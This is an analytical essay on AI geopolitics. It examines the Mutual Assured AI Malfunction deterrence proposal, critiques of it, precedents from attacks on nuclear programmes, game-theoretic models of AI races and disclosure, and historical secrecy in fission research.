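In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should threaten sabotage to stop each other from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

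The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. If that state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. A rival would want to stop the project in either case. The paper argues that it could, because leading AI projects depend on enormous data centres, a fragile supply of chips and companies that guard their secrets badly. A state that expects its project to be a target has less reason to start it.

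The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors. States that saw a rival approaching this point could escalate in steps:

- covert sabotage, for instance by degrading a training run;
- open cyberattacks;
- physical attacks on data centres;
- wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI.

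The rival could back down at any step. To lower the risk of war, states would discuss in advance which projects they could not accept, and would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a hostile act. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over a race, explains that if projects were protected well enough to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten each other only with missiles.

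*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published that September, says the plan also leads towards inspections. States can already spy on AI projects and sabotage them without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the danger of sabotage would persuade governments to accept verification, which they would otherwise have little reason to want.

### Could each side see enough?

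Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. He gives four reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits.

Arnold argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because new algorithms or better use of data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less hardware than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts, too fast for spies to gather and confirm the evidence, and they would have to watch many companies and sites. Spying can itself cause a crisis, since an agent checking on a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A state that fears sabotage will also have reason to spread false information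 that makes its projects look weaker than they are.

A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. High stakes make the second mistake more likely. If waiting too long would do a government 100 units of harm and attacking would do it 20, it would do better to attack whenever it thought the chance of a real bid was above 20 per cent. Each side might also attack early because it expected the other to do the same.

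Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold mainly in general terms. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. On speed, they say most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. On dispersed research, they point out that leading projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They assume intelligence agencies will spy anyway.

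They are right that MAIM did not create the danger, but that doesn't show that threats would reduce it. A government that has prepared an attack and announced it will carry it out may find it harder to wait for better evidence. Their point about hardware holds for now, but it will weaken quickly if the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling about sixfold a year.

### Where is the line?

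David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives his own views. He thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is that it lacks a line rivals can monitor. Companies automate AI research gradually, and a government could advance in steps that each seemed too small to fight over. If the line were drawn at full automation, it might be crossed too late for anyone to respond.

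He also finds the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make states accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat. A state could get around this by threatening other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would look like blackmail, and the rival might refuse.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. They argue that the United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. They also think talks and small acts of sabotage would gradually make the threshold clear.

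The power grid is a poor comparison, though, because a research project can cross a line without any outsider noticing. The United States would notice at once if its lights went out, even if it took longer to identify the attacker. A vague limit is therefore a bigger problem for research than for attacks, because the two sides may disagree about both what the rule is and whether anyone broke it. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or collecting large numbers of them. Those activities would be easier to watch, but governments would have to give up some useful AI.

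### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay an AI project without ending it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one if somebody interferes. They can also switch off threatened machines or move the work. In war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed progress. He admits the sample is small.

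A delay may not deter a government that expects to win permanent dominance. If the prize in the earlier example were worth 100 and the penalty remained 20, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 83 per cent for the threat to work. Abecassis concludes that states would probably have to threaten much wider attacks, which would be more dangerous for everyone.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, made a related objection in 2025. They argued that a government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would press on regardless if it expected a strong response. Even if one did, they argue, threats would help, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.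 In that case threats would slow a race and make it more expensive, but not prevent it, and the extra protection would make the project harder to watch.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats RAND's other objections. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and the first country to reach superintelligence might be able to block the attack. RAND warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and called the threats unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence.

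*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) bases its objections on the differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim's surviving weapons can almost certainly hit back, whereas AI progress is gradual and sabotage may fail. Hendrycks and Khoja say this comparison is misplaced because MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds and does not depend on retaliation.

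Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate, since China was only about six months behind the United States in early 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a short lead into an enormous one. They have no equally direct answer to the problem that the target can deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

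*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show how an AI race differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where *I* is the loss from acting, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons and *D* is the damage from retaliation. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be above 102 when π is 0.5, and above 910 when π is 0.1. A first strike is therefore much less attractive against weapons that can survive it. In the model's AI race, the loser has no such weapon, so waiting no longer means survival. This result assumes the winner would dominate completely. If nuclear weapons still worked against a state with superintelligence, waiting would be much safer.

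Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the disagreement, taking the United States as the leader in AI:

- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless;
- if so, a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage;
- if so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

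He multiplies these to get about 25 per cent, and describes this as the chance that MAIM would slow AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 42 per cent by his numbers. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. All three inputs are personal judgements.

Work from 2026 has moved towards plans that don't rely on attacks. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect its society and AI industry well enough to survive an attack. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also prefers making the AI industry more resilient, partly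 because this would avoid disrupting American progress.

These plans could reduce the fear of a sudden attack, but they would not enforce a limit on dangerous research, and could even make such a limit harder to check. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system, and also wants better intelligence about China's. If both countries followed his advice, each would hide more of its own system while trying to learn more about the other's.

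### Missiles and drones against data centres

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that people regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Less than a year later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them by August.

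The attacks show that data centres are easy to hit. Goldman quotes an insurer who thinks owners can do little to protect such large buildings against bombs and drones. But the attacks show that choosing the right target is hard. RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings. Cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it to another region.

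Amazon advised its customers to move their work elsewhere. A large training run would be harder to move because it needs many closely connected chips, so an attack might delay it for longer. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that the strikes did not end the region's AI ambitions. None of the strikes was an attack by one nuclear power on another, so they are weak evidence of what China or the United States would risk.

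### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Preventive attacks on nuclear sites are therefore a reasonable test of the idea, although the states attacked were much weaker than China or the United States.

| Attack | Delay | Secrecy and inspectors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Ended Iraq's most direct route to plutonium; experts dispute the overall delay | Iraq began a larger secret programme, which inspectors missed until 1991 |
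| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | No known replacement | Syria cleared the site, allowed one visit in 2008 and then refused to let inspectors return |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009 to 2010 | Estimates run from almost nothing to about two years | Inspectors stayed, and Iran replaced the damaged machines |
| Israeli and American strikes, Iran, June 2025 | Early official estimates ran from a few months to two years | Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |

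Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before it started up. International inspectors had been visiting the site, and French technicians worked there. Iraq had shown interest in a bomb, but its plans were not yet firm. After the attack, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist from detention and ordered a secret effort to enrich uranium, which did not need a large reactor.

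Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. Some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons turned out to be wrong, so these figures are uncertain. There is better evidence that the programme changed direction. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. She found that a decade after the attack, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

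Defenders of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. With a working reactor it might have had one, though it would have had to deceive the inspectors and the French. We can't know whether it would have succeeded. But the attack led Iraq to replace a visible project that outsiders could inspect with one that they did not find until Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War.

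**Syria.** The attack on Al Kibar is the strongest case for prevention. Israel destroyed the reactor before it began operating, and Syria is not known to have started another. Syria had depended on North Korean help and had no large nuclear industry of its own. After 2011 it was also fighting a civil war. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium on their one visit in 2008. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, but by then Syria had removed most of the evidence.

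Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds. It probably broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000, close to the 11 per cent that Abecassis gives. Iran replaced them, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising. But Stuxnet killed nobody and did not drive out the inspectors, whose cameras recorded workers removing large numbers of machines. The case is some evidence that MAIM's lower steps can avoid escalation, but it also suggests that they may not delay a rival much.

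**Iran since 2025.** The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that an early American intelligence assessment put the setback at only a few months. According to *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026), the Pentagon soon estimated one to two years.

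Later estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb also differ. A summary of *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) gives nine months before the June 2025 strikes and a year after them, an increase of only three months. JNS (2026), a Jewish news agency, gives three to six months before and nine to twelve after, an increase of about six. American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate by May 2026, despite two months of renewed war. By that estimate, Iran had come no closer to a bomb in almost a year, though it is unclear whether it had tried.

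The strikes also left a large gap in what outsiders know. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would contain at least 240 kilograms of uranium-235. That is more than nine times the "significant quantity" whose loss the IAEA aims to notice within a month. By November 2026 the agency had been unable to account for Iran's stock for 17 months. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

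Diplomacy has not yet restored access. In June 2026 the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The head of the IAEA said the deal would let inspectors return, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them. By September Iran was arguing that routine inspections were impossible while attacks continued, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, which is Iranian state media. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say there is no technical obstacle. Iran may also fear that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

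Iran may have moved some of its remaining work deeper underground. Israeli intelligence believes Iran took thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in autumn 2025 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*, 2026). Satellite images show more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year (Bermudez, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, 2026). *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) says an attack would require proof of nuclear activity inside. Inspectors could supply that proof, but Iran has kept them away from its bombed sites since the first strikes.

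These four cases fit a pattern, though they are too few to prove it. An attack works best when the target is a single plant that the state cannot replace by itself. A state that has trained people and another technical route can start again in a place that is harder to find. An AI project looks more like this second kind of target. Even if an attack destroyed all 100,000 of a project's chips, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would let the same team repeat the work a year later with about 16,700.

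### Slowing a project without proof

A government that suspects a rival can impose sanctions or block exports of important equipment without finding the hidden site. It also needs much weaker evidence for these measures than it would for a bombing.

In the first example, suppose export controls force the secret project to spend an extra 4 on smuggled or home-made equipment. Its average value falls from 10 − 30*q* to 6 − 30*q*, so the threat of 20 now works if the chance of discovery, *q*, is above 20 per cent instead of 33 per cent. Controls can therefore make a threat work that would otherwise be too weak. Smuggling also involves more people who might talk, as the A. Q. Khan network did.

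The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, but they did not stop the programme. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. Tighter American and European measures, which roughly halved Iran's oil exports in 2012, did help bring the country to serious negotiations. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000 and accepted much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief.

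The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. A state that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has little reason to comply, as with Iraq in the 1990s. Even severe sanctions may not stop a weapons program. North Korea tested six nuclear bombs between 2006 and 2017 as the sanctions against it tightened.

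The United States has restricted sales of leading AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls probably make large projects slower and more expensive, but smuggled chips may provide about a third of China's AI compute. Scarcity also gives Chinese companies a reason to make their algorithms more efficient, and DeepSeek showed that they can make large gains. If they switch to chips made in China, outsiders will find it harder to count the hardware.

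The chip controls are also a poor way to enforce a particular safety rule. They apply to a Chinese company whether its research is careful or reckless, so it gains nothing by being careful. The United States could offer to relax them in exchange for China complying with limits and inspections. But if the agreement failed, China could keep the chips it had already received. The offer would be safer if the chips went only to sites that inspectors could watch.

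### Is the open state more exposed?

Suppose an open state and a closed state each value a secret project at 10, and a state that is caught loses that value and incurs a penalty of 20. If the chance of discovery is 0.8 in the open state and 0.1 in the closed one, the project's expected value would be −14 for the open state and 7 for the closed state, so the threat would deter only the open state.

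AI already has some of this imbalance. Arnold thinks Chinese spies have the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax and China has fewer limits on watching its own citizens. Delaney also expects China to be able to follow technical work inside American projects. American companies are also ahead, which makes them the more likely target.

The difference may be smaller than 0.8 against 0.1, because very large data centres are hard to hide in either country and Chinese companies publish many of their models. Closed states can also have serious leaks. Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and Israel knew where to find several senior nuclear scientists when it killed them in June 2025.

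Openness can also protect a state that follows the rules, because its rivals can more easily see that it is complying and have less reason to attack it by mistake. In 2003 a US-led coalition invaded Iraq, a closed state, over weapons programmes it no longer had. Secrecy can still protect a state that breaks the rules from a justified penalty.

MAIM would require the open state to leave itself partly exposed on purpose. Delaney says that MAIM's supporters could oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for American AI projects, so that other countries could see into them and disable them without missiles. But the United States could not easily check that China had left its own projects equally open. As long as dangerous projects need more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, satellites give both sides some chance of finding them. If smaller projects become dangerous, reporters, courts and staff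 who can speak to them could still reveal American projects, but Chinese projects will be much harder to find.

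## Is research safer when rivals know how far each has got?

A state that can see its rival keeping to a limit has more reason to keep to it too. But knowing how advanced a rival's research is can make research less safe, because a government or company that learns a rival is close behind may hurry, and people who hurry tend to take less care.

### A race in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − *s*.

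A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, *e* at 1 and µ at 2, each team expects to win half the time if neither knows any capability, even its own. If both are fully safe and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 0.05, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.05. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now faces a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. The team gains nothing by cutting safety, so both teams stay fully safe.

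If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *c*/2. A weak team takes large risks because it will probably lose otherwise, while a strong team can be careful and still probably win. The stronger team still wins, so a disaster is likely only when both teams are weak.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap between them. The team that is behind can overtake the leader if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the gap. With *e* at 1, it gets nothing from losing, so it will try this whenever it can still keep some safety. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level until it equals the gap. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader can be fully safe.

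The table shows the chance of disaster for two pairs of teams, and the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average of all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public knowledge of each team's progress makes research safer when one team is far ahead and more dangerous when the race is close. In this example, three-quarters of all pairs are close enough for the leader to cut back on safety, so the harm outweighs the benefit on average.

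Even in this model, secrecy can make disaster more likely. If both *e* and µ are halved, the average chance of disaster is 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when they also know their rivals'. Total ignorance is still the safest case, but nobody can choose it as a policy. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because they did not know how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Researchers lose this ignorance as they make progress.

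### When luck matters more than a small lead

In that model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck by adding a number *m*, called decisiveness, that sets how much a small lead matters. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when *m* is 5, and 98 per cent when *m* is 20.

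When *m* is low, a state gains little by cutting safety, even if it knows the race is close. Public knowledge then does less harm, and it still reduces the pressure to cut safety when one state is far ahead. For one plotted set of values, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low in a new field and high near the end of a race. In 1939 and 1940, physicists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a government could not tell whether more money would achieve anything. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, openness about progress is safer early in a race and more dangerous in the last stage. But nobody can measure *m* in a real race, and a government that thinks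 it is close to winning may be wrong.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is mixed. They think that true figures might have prevented the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles quickly. In 1961 American officials learned that the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. However, the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so it kept building long after it knew the truth. Building more missiles is also different from taking less care over each one.

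Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states spend less on safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. How a state reacts to being far behind depends on how hostile the rivalry is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a state that is behind will hold off using a risky technology if the rivalry is moderate, but a wide gap between bitter enemies can make the race more dangerous.

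### Time to respond

In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once. Real rivals can slow down or speed up as they get news, which strengthens the case for openness.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Each firm can keep to the safe pace as long as it sees the other doing so, and race otherwise. But firms can hide their newest models until release, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts.

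Suppose that:

- full speed is twice the safe pace;
- a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 60 per cent and lowers its rival's at 30 per cent;
- the yearly rate of disaster is 20 per cent once AI is ahead of safety research;
- firms discount future profits at 50 per cent a year.

By their formula, the firms will then keep to the safe pace only if each can see the other's internal progress within about 13 months. They would race no matter how open they were if disaster were much less likely, and could hold back even with long delays if it were much more likely. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies to report on unreleased models, and name METR, an American group that tests AI systems, as a possible example.

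Faster news can also do harm when the two sides barely trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model firms that must decide when to stop for good, and each fears that the other will never stop. In their example, disaster arrives after a year of racing on average, if time is measured in years. Suppose each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The effect of openness then depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive:

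| Average delay | What two willing firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Stop together on a date they both expect |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Neither stops, because each prefers to wait for proof |
| Less than about 7 months | One can stop first and expect the other to follow |

Moderately better monitoring could therefore break an arrangement that worked when monitoring was poor. The numbers are only illustrative, and firms that trust each other more can keep to a common stopping date even when news reaches them sooner.

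### Progress, methods and safety measures

Rivals can learn how advanced a project is without learning how it works. They can also learn about its safety measures. These three kinds of knowledge have different effects. The two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 can again serve as an example, with enmity set at 1.

| What the teams learn | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | 0.75 | 25% |
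| Each other's capability | 0.3 | 70% |
| Each other's capability, and the weaker team gets methods that raise it to 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Each other's capability, and both get a way to be safe at half the cost in speed | 0.6 | 40% |

Among rival teams, sharing research methods is the most dangerous kind of openness because it helps those behind catch up. Sharing an easier way to work safely reduces the danger, because teams then have less to gain by skipping precautions.

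Methods can still be useful in a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the leading state shares other technical discoveries and the state that is behind gives up one dangerous kind of research. The pact does not need an outside enforcer if both sides do better by keeping it. The leading state would have to choose discoveries that do not help with the forbidden work.

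A team that shows how careful it is can encourage its rival to be careful too, or can give the rival a chance to overtake. In the example, if the stronger team commits to full safety and the weaker team can see this, the weaker team can win with a safety level just under 0.7. In a longer race, the stronger team could respond.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and let each choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Seeing the other player choose the unsafe option nearly doubled the odds that a player would do the same in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

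These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found no effect. Both players could always see each other's choices, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have been more careful if they had known less. The results do suggest that people copy a rival's carelessness, which makes it risky to reveal poor safety measures.

It is also hard to publish safety information without revealing anything else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that safety research can also make AI more capable. The paper adds that two countries jointly estimating the danger of AI cyberattacks might need detailed knowledge of each other's computer networks, which would also help an attacker.

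A competitor may infer from a safety warning that the developer has made progress, even if the warning contains no technical detail. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a danger and must decide whether to report it. In one numerical example, 61 per cent of public warnings cause a rival to speed up. If laboratories can also report confidentially to the people who can fix the problem, the figure falls to 8 per cent, and more laboratories report what they find.

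### The physicists who stopped publishing

In 1939, nuclear physicists had to decide what to publish. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found in Berlin at the end of 1938 that neutrons can split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, was working in New York. He saw that if each split released more neutrons, these could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible.

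In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists keep such results private. The next month, he and Walter Zinn measured about two new neutrons for each uranium nucleus that split. Enrico Fermi, doing similar work at Columbia University, disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication. Joliot-Curie's team refused. They published evidence of the new neutrons in March and an estimate of their number in April, so the Americans published too. That April, scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

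Szilard had more success in 1940, after the war had started. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. That summer, American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee of scientists, who could ask authors to delay publication. The system came too late to stop an American journal from publishing the discovery of neptunium, a step on the way to plutonium.

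Keeping Fermi's graphite measurement secret may have affected Germany's reactor work. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite and got a worse result, probably because his sample was impure. German scientists turned to heavy water, which was scarce. They might have corrected the mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure. But some historians think German officials knew that purer graphite could work and rejected it as too expensive.

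The silence also made the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov suspicious. In 1940 he had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

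Flerov had worked out from the missing papers that the research was important, but he could not learn from them how to build anything. Soviet spies later supplied many of the methods, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say this probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet leaders already had spy reports on British bomb research before Flerov wrote, so it is hard to say how much his letter influenced their decision to resume work later that year.

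Secrecy about German progress, by contrast, may have hastened the American bomb project. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter drafted with Szilard that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. He said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. By November 1944, American investigators had found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the United States carried on. Once a project is close to success, its leaders may want to finish it even without a rival.

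### Protecting AI methods from theft

The strongest case for secrecy in AI resembles Szilard's case for hiding the graphite result. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a project that stole two years' worth of new methods would need 1,250 chips instead of 10,000, probably too few for satellites to detect.

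A company can keep a finished model on a few protected servers, but the company's methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. An employee can reveal a method in conversation or by leaving a screen in view. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal or leak methods. The experts they consulted thought that routes through people, such as recruiting an employee, were practical even for attackers with few resources.

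Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person and computer system access to only part of the work. They describe five levels of security. The first two are close to normal good practice in the industry, and the third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme to catch disloyal staff. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-style background checks, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Companies might need government help to reach these levels, and the research would probably slow down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how much protection is worth the drawbacks.

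Secrecy can slow research, which may be an advantage for safety. Its more serious drawback is that fewer people can check the work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to increase secrecy, making proper public debate about the dangers harder. The paper also predicts that a race would make the United States and China less able to cooperate on safety research. Compartmentalisation can even hide a danger from a project's own staff if the danger comes from a combination of parts that few of them see together.

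Secrecy kept outside scientists from checking American nuclear weapons research for dangerous mistakes. Edward Teller worried during the war that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and they were right, but only people inside the project could check the calculation. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Outside physicists might also have missed the error, but they had no chance to find it because the work was secret.

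Secrecy harms an open state more than a closed one, which has less outside scrutiny to lose. But a company could let outsiders judge its progress and safety without revealing its methods. Independent evaluators could examine its unreleased models and publish only the models' capabilities and safeguards. The evaluators would become targets for spies, and publishing capabilities alone could still speed up a close race. The evaluators would also need to be free to publish bad news, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether those in a closed state were.

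## Can public alarm make researchers in a closed state more careful?

A warning about dangerous research can work without inspectors or threats if it convinces the researchers that they would be among the victims. Scientists in a closed state can often read foreign journals even when foreigners can't visit their laboratories. If they decide that a project might kill them or bring down their government, they have a selfish reason to stop.

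### What a warning has to change

Let *r* be a developer's own estimate of the chance that a project ends in disaster, *B* what it gains if the project goes well, and *L* what it loses in a disaster. The developer will proceed if

(1 − *r*)*B* > *rL*

which is the same as saying that *r* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). With *B* at 10 and *L* at 40, the limit is 0.2. A developer who puts the risk at 0.1 expects to gain 5 on average. If a warning raises its estimate to 0.25, it expects to lose 2.5 and stops.

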